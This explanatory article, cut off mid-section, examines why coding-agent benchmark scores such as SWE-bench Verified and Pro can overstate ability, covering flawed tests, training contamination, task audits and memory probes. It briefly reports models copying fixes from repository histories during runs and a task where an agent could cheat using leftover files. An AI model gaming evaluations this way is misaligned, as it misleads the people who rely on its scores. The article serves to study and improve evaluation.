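# How coding-agent benchmark scores can overstate ability: saturation, contamination, weak tests and scaffold tuning

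## How coding agents are scored, and where a score can go wrong

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read files, run commands and edit a program. Developers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming problems with automatic tests. The main score is the percentage of problems for which the agent's code passes the tests. AI companies publish that score in launch announcements, and their customers rely on it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 enterprise chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine factor in choosing a model.

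A benchmark score can overstate an agent's ability. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find them while working on the task. The tests may pass incorrect code, and the software around the model may work better on the benchmark than in ordinary programming. Scores can also understate ability, because some tests fail correct code. Most research on these problems concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, and two later versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

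### How a resolved issue becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers keep and share code. A project's repository holds its files and a record of past changes to them. Users post issues, which are bug reports or requests for features. A developer who wants to resolve an issue submits a pull request, which is a set of edits to the code, often with new tests that check them. If the project's maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it into the repository. A resolved issue leaves behind a description of a problem, a solution and often some tests, which together are nearly everything a benchmark needs.

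To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each candidate, they added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the rest of the pull request and ran them again. They discarded candidates in which no test went from failing to passing, and those that produced installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks. Each task's reference solution, or *gold patch*, is the pull request without its test changes. On average, it edits 33 lines in a codebase of about 438,000 lines.

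One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and included the code that caused the crash. The test from the merged pull request calls `kernS` on the same expression and checks the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task because the request is clear and any correct fix will pass.

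The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. The tests that decide the result are called *hidden tests* because the agent does not receive them. They come in two sets. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the agent fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the agent has not broken anything that used to work. When the agent finishes, a program called the *grader* applies the agent's edits, runs both sets and records a pass only if every test passes. One attempt by one agent at one task is a *trial*, and the score is the percentage of tasks that end in a pass.

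Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of their tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so on the other 60% a single test checks the requested behaviour. A median of 51 further tests per task check existing behaviour, but these do not cover the whole project. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request's tests touched (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*), so an agent can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

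### False passes and false fails

A *false pass* is a change that passes the hidden tests but does not do what the task asked. One common cause is *low-coverage tests*, which check only part of the request, so incomplete work can pass.

A *false fail* is a change that does what the task asked but fails the tests anyway. *Overly strict tests* cause false fails by requiring an implementation detail the request never mentioned, such as a particular function name. An *underspecified request* causes them by leaving out behaviour that the tests check. OpenAI first called these two flaws narrow tests and wide tests, and both pairs of names are still used.

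A task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has both an underspecified issue and an overly specific test. A user reported that one function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning, which the issue does not request. The warning must also match the exact wording that the project's developers chose while discussing the pull request. The agent cannot see that discussion, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

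Mismatches like this arise from how the tasks were created. The developers wrote the tests to check one particular change that they could already see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that they were not trying to define what every acceptable solution must do. They also had human reviewers to catch whatever the tests missed. For the same reason, a change can satisfy the request and still not be *mergeable*, meaning good enough for the project's maintainers to accept into the code base.

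### From HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified

Before SWE-bench, the standard coding benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems from 2021. Most are self-contained and can be solved in a few lines of code. SWE-bench was far harder. The best model in its 2023 paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

In that first experiment, Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to select files from the repository, pasted them into the prompt and had the model write its edits in one go. Other researchers then built *scaffolds*, software that gives a model tools, prompts and a working loop so that it can open files, run code and try again. A model with a scaffold is now called an agent, and its score depends heavily on the scaffold. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later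 one. The maintainers of SWE-bench now also run every model in the same minimal scaffold so that readers can compare the models themselves.

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI suspected that flawed tasks were keeping the figure low. It hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the request was and for how far the tests excluded valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of these ratings was 2 or higher, and it discarded others because of problems the developers noted in comments. In all, it removed 68.3% of the tasks. To make up the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it kept as many of the longer remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. With the best available scaffold, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the increase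 reflects easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which fits OpenAI's view that the original benchmark understated ability.

Both rating scales concerned false fails. A reviewer who noticed that wrong code could pass the tests could report it only in a free-text field. Verified therefore protects much better against scores that are too low than against ones that are too high.

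The work in Verified is also narrower than the phrase "real software issues" suggests. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, found that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. The reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three tasks had estimates above four hours. The gold patches also suggest that most tasks are small, with an average of 5 changed lines in the shortest group and 14 in the next. The time estimates may still be optimistic, because when the evaluation group METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, they needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to settle the matter.

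Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Some contain a suggested fix, which other researchers have described as a leak of the solution. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include one. They conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium problems in Python repositories on its own. It would be little evidence that the model can design a system or work from a vague request. This limit comes largely from how the tasks were selected. A pull request that resolves one issue and includes tests is usually a small, self-contained repair, and the reviewers then removed whatever was unclear.

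### SWE-bench Pro and the problem of known answers

Another drawback of using issues from popular public projects is that their solutions are also public. *Training-time contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes the task, its solution or its tests. *Run-time contamination* occurs when the agent finds the known solution while working, for example on the web or in the repository's history.

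*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce training-time contamination and make the tasks harder. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The team published 731 of these, kept 858 private to check later for overfitting, and took the other 276 from start-ups' private code. The public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code. The team expected these licences to deter companies from training on the code, but they don't prove that it stayed out of the training data. The team also left out small edits, and the average gold patch changes 107 lines across four files.

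They also rewrote the requests to prevent false fails. Each task comes with a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. When the team removed these additions, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false fails, but part of it may reflect real difficulty, because without the requirements the agent also has to decide what to build.

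None of this deals with run-time contamination, which depends on how the tester sets up the trial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The remedy is a *sealed run*, a trial without open internet access or the repository history that contains the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes cutting off the network and deleting all history later than the original issue.

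### The rise in scores

The best score on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited the benchmark to see whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. After finding faulty tests and contamination, it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro. Scores on Pro's public tasks were already climbing fast, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

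The size of the rise on Pro depends on the starting score. The 23.3% figure matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2. At high effort, the same model scored 25.9% under those limits but 41.8% in the paper's main results. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is about 38 points instead of 57. That is still large, but looser spending limits may explain some of the apparent progress.

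Developers' own figures from June 2026 are higher still on Verified. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. On Pro, the same models scored 80.3%, 80.0% and 69.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. The gap between the top two models on Verified is only two or three tasks, so it means very little. A benchmark is *saturated* when leading agents score so high, or so alike, that it no longer separates them.

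A score of 95.5% is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found about 82 tasks in Verified with flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. An agent that fails only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks must have passed at least about 60 of those 82. The auditors may have been too strict, the newer models may be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, or the models may have seen the missing details in training. The score alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

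AI companies acknowledge in notes to their results that models may have memorised some benchmark problems. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's score on Pro with an asterisk and remarked that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic stated in a footnote to Claude Opus 4.7's results that its screens for memorisation had flagged some problems in Verified and Pro.

Newer benchmarks use newly written tasks. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for existing open-source projects and kept 76 of them private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores are not comparable with those on Verified or Pro, because the graders award partial credit and Pigott chose the final tasks for being difficult for current models.

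### The arithmetic of a score

A short formula shows how errors in the tests turn ability into a score. Let *a* be the share of tasks that the agent truly solves. Let *f* be the false-fail rate, the share of those solved tasks on which the hidden tests fail the agent's work. Let *w* be the false-pass rate, the share of the unsolved tasks on which the agent's work passes. Then:

observed pass rate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

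Suppose, using invented values, that an agent truly solves 60% of the tasks, *f* is 0.05 and *w* is 0.25. Correct work that passes contributes 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 to the score, and false passes contribute 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. The score is 67%, and about 15% of the passes (0.10 / 0.67) are false. False passes add ten points to the score and false fails subtract three, so the score is seven points above the agent's true rate.

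The balance shifts with the strength of the agent, even if the tests stay the same:

| Truly solved | Score | Score minus truly solved | False passes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | +16 points | 38% |
| 60% | 67% | +7 points | 15% |
| 80% | 81% | +1 point | 6% |
| 90% | 88% | −2 points | 3% |

A weak agent has more chances for a false pass because it leaves more tasks unsolved, while a strong agent has more correct work that a faulty test can fail. At these rates, the errors cancel out when the true rate is *w*/(*w* + *f*), or about 83%, and above that point the score is too low. The errors also shrink the differences between agents, so a ten-point difference in ability appears as seven points in the score. Real agents will not share the same *f* and *w*, however. One that often gives up and submits nothing will collect few false passes, while one that always submits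 something plausible may collect many.

Contamination works differently, because it raises *a* itself. If a model reproduces a gold patch from memory, the change is correct and the task counts as truly solved, but the memory doesn't help on new work. Suppose the agent above would solve only 45% of comparable tasks it had never met. Its benchmark score would still be 60%, even if the tests produced no false passes or false fails. A scaffold tuned to the benchmark can have the same effect. For this reason, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats strict tests as only one of three conditions for inferring capability from a passing score. The solution must also be independent of earlier or in-task exposure, and the benchmark must resemble the work the agent is meant to do.

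Contamination can also lower *f*. A model trained on the merged change may use the exact function name that an overly strict test requires, while an equally capable model without that training would fail. OpenAI found evidence of this on Verified, where models trained on a problem were more likely to pass it because they had details that the request left out.

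## Reviews of the tasks: requests and tests that do not match

A score does not show which of an agent's failures are false fails. To find out, someone has to compare the request with the tests and judge whether a competent programmer could have passed them. OpenAI has done this for Verified and Pro, and other researchers have used AI agents to do it.

### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified

For its February 2026 review, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had underspecified requests and 5.1% had other problems.

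The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose because o3 struggled with them. If the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not review, had no flaws, the share for all of Verified would be 16.4%. Those tasks probably contain few tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 passed them reliably, but they may well contain tests that accept incorrect ones. Such tests help a model pass every time, which would have kept a task out of the sample, so the review was poorly suited to finding them.

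All of the flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, which looked for the same two faults. By 2026 OpenAI also had dozens of attempts at each task to examine, which made it easier to notice tests that repeatedly rejected correct solutions.

### Two flawed tasks

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable should hold. In the user's example, a class takes `a: str = None`, and the user would like the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

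A programmer could meet that request in many ways. Pylint's developers put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If the agent's code has no `get_annotation` in the same module, Python raises an import error before running any of the tests in that file, and the agent fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function that looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it misses the answer *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should return 0, because both 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are divisible by 17. The merged pull request resolved this issue and two others, and made the function work when *p* is not prime. The request in Verified contains only the issue about the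 missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

The missing information is easier to guess in the SymPy task than in the pylint task. A thorough programmer might support composite moduli without being asked, but could not learn from pylint's code what its developers would name a function that did not exist yet. Both tasks would be easy to repair. The pylint test could check the diagram instead of importing the function, and the SymPy request could include the other two issues.

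### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 review suggests that the requirements Deng and colleagues added to Pro's requests were not enough to prevent such mismatches. An automated filter read the request, the tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In the agent-assisted review, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task with access to its repository. They could run the tests and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

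In parallel, five software engineers assessed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the request, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Besides the strict tests and underspecified requests from February, both reviews looked for low-coverage tests and misleading requests. Misleading requests point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers considered the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

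The engineers flagged about 69 tasks for tests that let incomplete work through, and the agent-assisted review flagged about 30. Without these tasks, the engineers' count of broken tasks falls to about 180 and the agent-assisted count to about 170. Most of the gap between the two reviews therefore comes from these tasks, and the reviews nearly agree on how many tasks block correct work, although they may not have picked the same ones.

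Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are better at exposing strict tests than loose ones, so the 9.4% figure for low-coverage tests may be too low. Other researchers have looked for loose tests more directly, by running extra tests on changes that had already passed. However, the engineers may have been too ready to find fault, because they saw only tasks that were already under suspicion, with no sound ones mixed in for comparison.

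The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of Pro falls between the two counts. The company now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically to test models, to replace those assembled from old pull requests.

### How high a fair score can go

If passing a flawed task requires inside knowledge, such as a memory of the merged change, a model without that knowledge can score no higher than the share of sound tasks. If the 82 tasks are the only flawed ones in Verified, 418 of its 500 tasks are sound and the limit is about 84%.

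The ceiling for Pro also depends on whether tasks with low-coverage tests count as broken. OpenAI says they do, but these tests do not reject correct solutions, so a capable agent can still pass the tasks fairly.

| Benchmark and review | Tasks that block a fair solver | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI's engineers | 82 of 500 | 83.6% |
| Pro, agent-assisted review | 200 of 731 | 72.6% |
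| Pro, agent-assisted review, low-coverage tasks left passable | 170 of 731 | 76.7% |
| Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% |
| Pro, engineers, low-coverage tasks left passable | 180 of 731 | 75.4% |

Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro, higher than all of these figures. Anthropic reported both scores in June 2026 as averages over five trials, and still said that human engineers had confirmed the Verified tasks were solvable.

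How far a score exceeds the ceiling matters more than the fact that it does. Let *b* be the share of flawed tasks and *g* the share of those that the agent passes anyway. Even if the agent passes every sound task,

highest possible score = (1 − *b*) + *bg*

To score 95.5% on Verified, where 16.4% of tasks are flawed (*b* = 0.164), an agent must pass at least 73% of the flawed tasks (*g* = 0.73), or about 60 of 82. To score 80.3% on Pro, it needs to pass only 28% of the flawed tasks if all 200 in the agent-assisted count are flawed, or 15% if the low-coverage ones can be passed without guessing. Occasional good guesses could account for 15%, but 73% would be much harder to reach by guessing.

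An agent can legitimately pass some broken tasks by guessing. If a request has two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, an agent that picks at random will pass half the time. A *g* of 0.5 would raise the ceiling on Verified to 91.8%. An agent can also beat chance by following the project's conventions, which is part of a programmer's skill. The true ceiling is likely to be higher than the one in the table for these reasons, but it could also be lower, because OpenAI never checked the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and o3 may have passed some of those using remembered details.

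OpenAI has direct evidence that inside knowledge helps models solve tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the request does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had perhaps added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. This led OpenAI to probe several companies' models for memorized benchmark content, which it found in every model tested.

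The best published score at that time was 80.9%, below the 84% ceiling. An agent can evidently pass dozens of flawed tasks and still score below the ceiling if it fails enough of the sound ones. A score above the ceiling is a good reason to look for contamination, but contamination is also possible below it.

### Reviews by AI agents

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it reviewed. When it withdrew its support for Pro, its latest published score there, for GPT-5.5, was almost 22 points behind Mythos 5. An outside count is therefore useful, and *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its program, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses AI agents for the whole review. In the main study, these agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

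One agent downloads a benchmark and writes a script that sorts the material for each task into a standard layout. Another agent then checks the request, the tests, the reference solution and any other files for flaws. It has to cite a file as evidence for each flaw and suggest a repair.

To rate severity, the agent imagines giving the request, without the tests, to five experienced developers and judges whether most of them would pass the tests. A flaw is major if even an expert could not work out the missing information, or if the tests check something other than what the request describes. It is minor if a competent developer could work out what is missing with some effort, for example by consulting documentation or the project's history. A task counts as sound if it is clear but hard, or if the request is vague but the expected approach is standard in the field.

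Wang and colleagues applied this to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine fields and found major flaws in 25.7% of them. In coding, 14.1% of the 5,041 tasks had major flaws, and only mathematics had a lower rate. The rate varied widely among coding benchmarks. The program found major flaws in 21 of the 500 tasks in Verified, 85 of the 731 in Pro, and 70 of the 200 it examined in SWE-bench-Live, which draws on more recent issues. The low rate for Verified suggests that the 2024 screening removed many bad tasks, though it missed others.

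These counts are far below OpenAI's, so they imply higher ceilings. With 21 blocked tasks, the ceiling on Verified would be 95.8%, just above Mythos 5's score. With 85, the ceiling on Pro would be 88.4%, well above the best result. If these counts are right, models could have reached the top scores without inside knowledge.

The counts are probably too low, though, because they come from the program's static mode, in which the agent reads only the files that define the task. Its trajectory mode also gives the agent records of earlier attempts and their test results. Across eight benchmarks, trajectory mode flagged 8.5% more tasks as having major flaws. Static mode caught only about half of the major issues that trajectory mode reported. Wang and colleagues take that overlap as a sign that static mode is robust. It could equally mean that reading the files alone misses a large share of serious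 flaws, or that trajectory mode reports too many.

Wang and colleagues checked the program independently against Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out at the command line. Its maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from those repairs that could mislead an agent. The program had found 14 of them (66.7%), or 17 (81%) if partial matches count. Of its 24 findings on the repaired tasks, 58.3% matched one of the maintainers' issues exactly and 70.8% at least partly. Some of the unmatched findings may still be correct, because the maintainers did not set out to list every flaw. The team also checked 11 findings on tasks that the maintainers had left alone, and judged eight correct and one partly correct.

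One of the matches is much like the pylint task. The agent has to install Windows 3.11 in an emulator and set it up so that other programs can send it keystrokes. The test works only if the emulator listens at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path that is not in the request. One of the misses was a task in which an agent could cheat by using leftover files. A single miss is weak evidence, but this flaw raises scores, and OpenAI's agent-assisted review also reported fewer loose tests than its engineers did.

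On Verified, the team manually checked 25 major findings from trajectory mode and agreed with 23. The program also marked pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 as having major flaws, without searching the web or looking up the pull requests. In a wider sample from 12 benchmarks, 73% of the major findings from static mode were fully correct. Outside reviewers would have made these checks more convincing, but the results are good enough to make the program a useful first filter. A static audit costs about $0.42 per task on Verified, or about $210 for all 500 tasks.

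BenchGuard, a simpler tool with the same purpose, puts a task's request, reference solution, grader and environment settings in a single prompt and has a model search for contradictions among them (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*). Its developers first tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects it found. In one task, the request asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader checked for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

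BenchGuard found those 12 defects itself, so they cannot show how many others it missed. A set of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench allows a fairer test, because experts had already revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of these issues (54.2%). Five models together identified 20 (83.3%), at a total cost of less than $15.

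Pooling the five models' findings left 383 to sort through, many of them duplicates or matters of taste. They also included flaws that the experts had overlooked. In one task, the reference solution leaves out two samples, but the request doesn't mention this exclusion. All five models flagged the mismatch.

On the same 50 tasks and with the same model, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard found 13, a difference too small to rank the two tools. BenchGuard's results also apply only indirectly to SWE-bench, because Tu and colleagues left benchmarks built from repository issues to future work. The closest benchmark they examined was ProgramBench, where models rebuild programs from scratch. BenchGuard reported 114 likely flaws in 45 of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, and the maintainers have so far confirmed some of them.

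### Scores without the flawed tasks

If flawed tasks mainly cause false fails, scores should rise when those tasks are left out. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing every task in which trajectory mode had found a major or minor flaw, then recalculating scores from published task-by-task results. The average score rose by 9.9 points on Verified and by 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2. The top entry on Verified, which combined Claude Opus 4.5 with a scaffold from the company Sonar, rose from 79.2% to 90.8%.

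The ranking also changed. The same scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose eight places, and an agent from the company EPAM fell eight, but the top three entries on Verified kept their positions.

If bad tasks mostly inflated scores, one would expect the opposite. The program looks for loose tests as well as strict ones, and removing tasks with loose tests should lower scores. Strict tests and incomplete requests evidently had the larger effect among the tasks it flagged. Taken alone, flawed tasks may therefore often make agents look weaker than they are.

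The size of the rise in score after flagged tasks are removed is a less reliable guide to how much weaker those tasks made the agent look. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, including 20 of 80 that an auditor has flagged. Without the flagged tasks, it has passed 380 of 420, and its score rises from 80% to 90.5%. The score would rise by the same amount if the 80 tasks were fair but hard, because leaving out any group of tasks with a below-average pass rate raises the score.

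Trajectory mode adds to this difficulty, because the auditing agent can see which attempts failed and may look for flaws in the task to excuse them. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that agents had passed many of the flagged tasks. The auditor was therefore not just relabelling failures, but it remains unclear whether the flaws caused the failures on the flagged tasks that agents failed. The hand check of Verified is better evidence, since 23 of 25 major findings held up.

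Minor flaws are a weaker reason for dropping a task. The program defines them as flaws that a competent developer can overcome with some effort, so an agent that fails such a task may lack the skill. Dropping only the tasks with major flaws raises scores on Verified by about 5 points on average, and the Sonar entry reaches 84.1% instead of 90.8%. This smaller gain is easier to defend as an estimate of how much flawed tasks lowered these agents' scores.

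A better experiment would repair the tasks and run the agents again. The effect might differ between agents. Tu and colleagues report that the corrected version of ScienceAgentBench raised the scores of some model set-ups and lowered those of others.

The leading entries in the recalculation for Verified had original scores between about 75% and 79%. Mythos 5, at 95.5%, has far fewer failures that fairer tests could turn into passes. If it passed all 82 tasks that OpenAI considers flawed, removing them would lower its score slightly, to 94.6%. If it passed only about 60 of them, the minimum possible, it must have passed every sound task, and its score would rise to 100%. Strict tests can therefore lower its score by at most 4.5 points.

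## Memory probes: whether models already know the answers

The inside knowledge that helps models pass flawed tasks could have come from their training data. The tasks are old enough to make exposure likely. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a finding that 94% of SWE-bench's issues are older than the training cut-offs of the most common models. The companies behind the leading models keep their training data secret, so researchers look for signs of memory in what a model writes.

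### Overlap with training text

If a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for benchmark problems. In 2024, Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared training text with HumanEval and a similar set of short problems called MBPP. According to Ganhotra, they found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most similar to the training text and the least similar. Problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, which could explain some of the gap.

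Zhou and colleagues searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model, for copies of benchmark tasks and had experts check the matches. They found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of the full SWE-bench, according to Prathifkumar and colleagues. Those figures apply only to StarCoder, and other companies may have collected more of the benchmark or filtered more of it out.

When a training set is secret, outsiders can check only whether the material was available to collect. A tool called *AgentSeal* does this for SWE-bench Pro by searching public code sources for the benchmark's public tasks, gold patches and tests. Its developers point out that finding a patch online does not prove that any model memorised it.

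### Naming the file from the issue alone

A programmer usually has to look through the code to find which file to change. A model that names the right file without seeing any code must be relying on clues in the issue, knowledge from training or luck.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the text of an issue and the name of its repository, then asked for one file path. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the models were right 60% to 76% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

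The team then ran the same test on other tasks. Accuracy was 57% to 71% on 200 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, and 50% to 68% on 217 mostly newer issues from the same repositories. On 245 tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, no model got above 53%. About a quarter of the issues in these sets contained a file path or an import statement that could reveal the answer, but the pattern remained after the team removed them.

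Liang and colleagues attribute the drops in score to two kinds of memory. The best score on newer issues is 8 points lower than the best on Verified, which they attribute to memory of particular tasks. The best score on other projects is another 15 points lower, which they attribute to a bias towards SWE-bench's repositories.

However, a model can be familiar with a repository without remembering a particular task. A model that has read a lot of Django's code may know that the rules for valid usernames are in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, as an experienced Django developer would. This knowledge helps with real work on Django but not with a company's private code.

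Even the 8-point drop has other possible explanations. Reviewers removed vague requests from Verified, which probably makes the right file easier to guess. But some of the newer issues may also have been in the models' training data, so the drop could understate the effect of memory.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, which they chose from five other Python projects and checked for clarity. They also used tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new issues. In one version of the test the models saw only the issue, and in another they also saw a list of the repository's files. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

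| Tasks | Named every changed file, issue only | Named at least one, issue only | Named at least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

The first column has the most striking gap, which Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise, but it exaggerates the difference between the benchmarks. Naming every file and naming at least one are the same when a patch changes only one file, so the first two columns differ only because of patches that change several. They differ by 8 points on Verified and 31 on BeetleBox, so BeetleBox probably has many more of these patches, which would make naming every file harder for any model.

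The second column is a fairer comparison. If anything, it favours the other benchmarks, because a larger change gives the model more files that would count as a hit. Verified still leads by at least about 30 points.

With a file list, the model did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on Verified. Much of its advantage on Verified therefore seems to come from knowing which files exist, and it could know this from familiarity with the repositories. Prathifkumar and colleagues doubt the familiarity explanation, because a model that had learned the layout of open-source projects should also know other popular ones. But popular projects do not all appear equally often in training data. People have written far more about Django, Verified's main source, than about LangChain, a much newer project in BeetleBox.

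### Reproducing the code

Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could reproduce code. They removed from a file every function that the gold patch changed, then gave a model the rest of the file and the issue and asked it to write the missing functions. They measured how many of the five-token sequences in its answer also appeared in the real code. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

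The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the seven outside projects. This pattern suggests that models had memorised code from the benchmark's tasks. Familiarity with the repositories cannot easily explain it, because overlap on the newer issues was almost as low as on the outside projects. However, most of a repaired function is usually older code, so a high overlap does not show that the model remembered the repair.

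In a third test, the models saw only the lines just before a change and had to continue the file. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, so there is no comparison set, and it is unclear how many matches were short changes that a good programmer could have predicted.

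### OpenAI's probe of three models

The most direct way to find out whether a model remembers a solution is to ask the model for it. For its February 2026 study, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified.

GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reveal details of the task. It could adapt to earlier replies and change its questions, the general instructions to the model and even the opening words of the model's answer. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

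The published examples differ in how much they prove:

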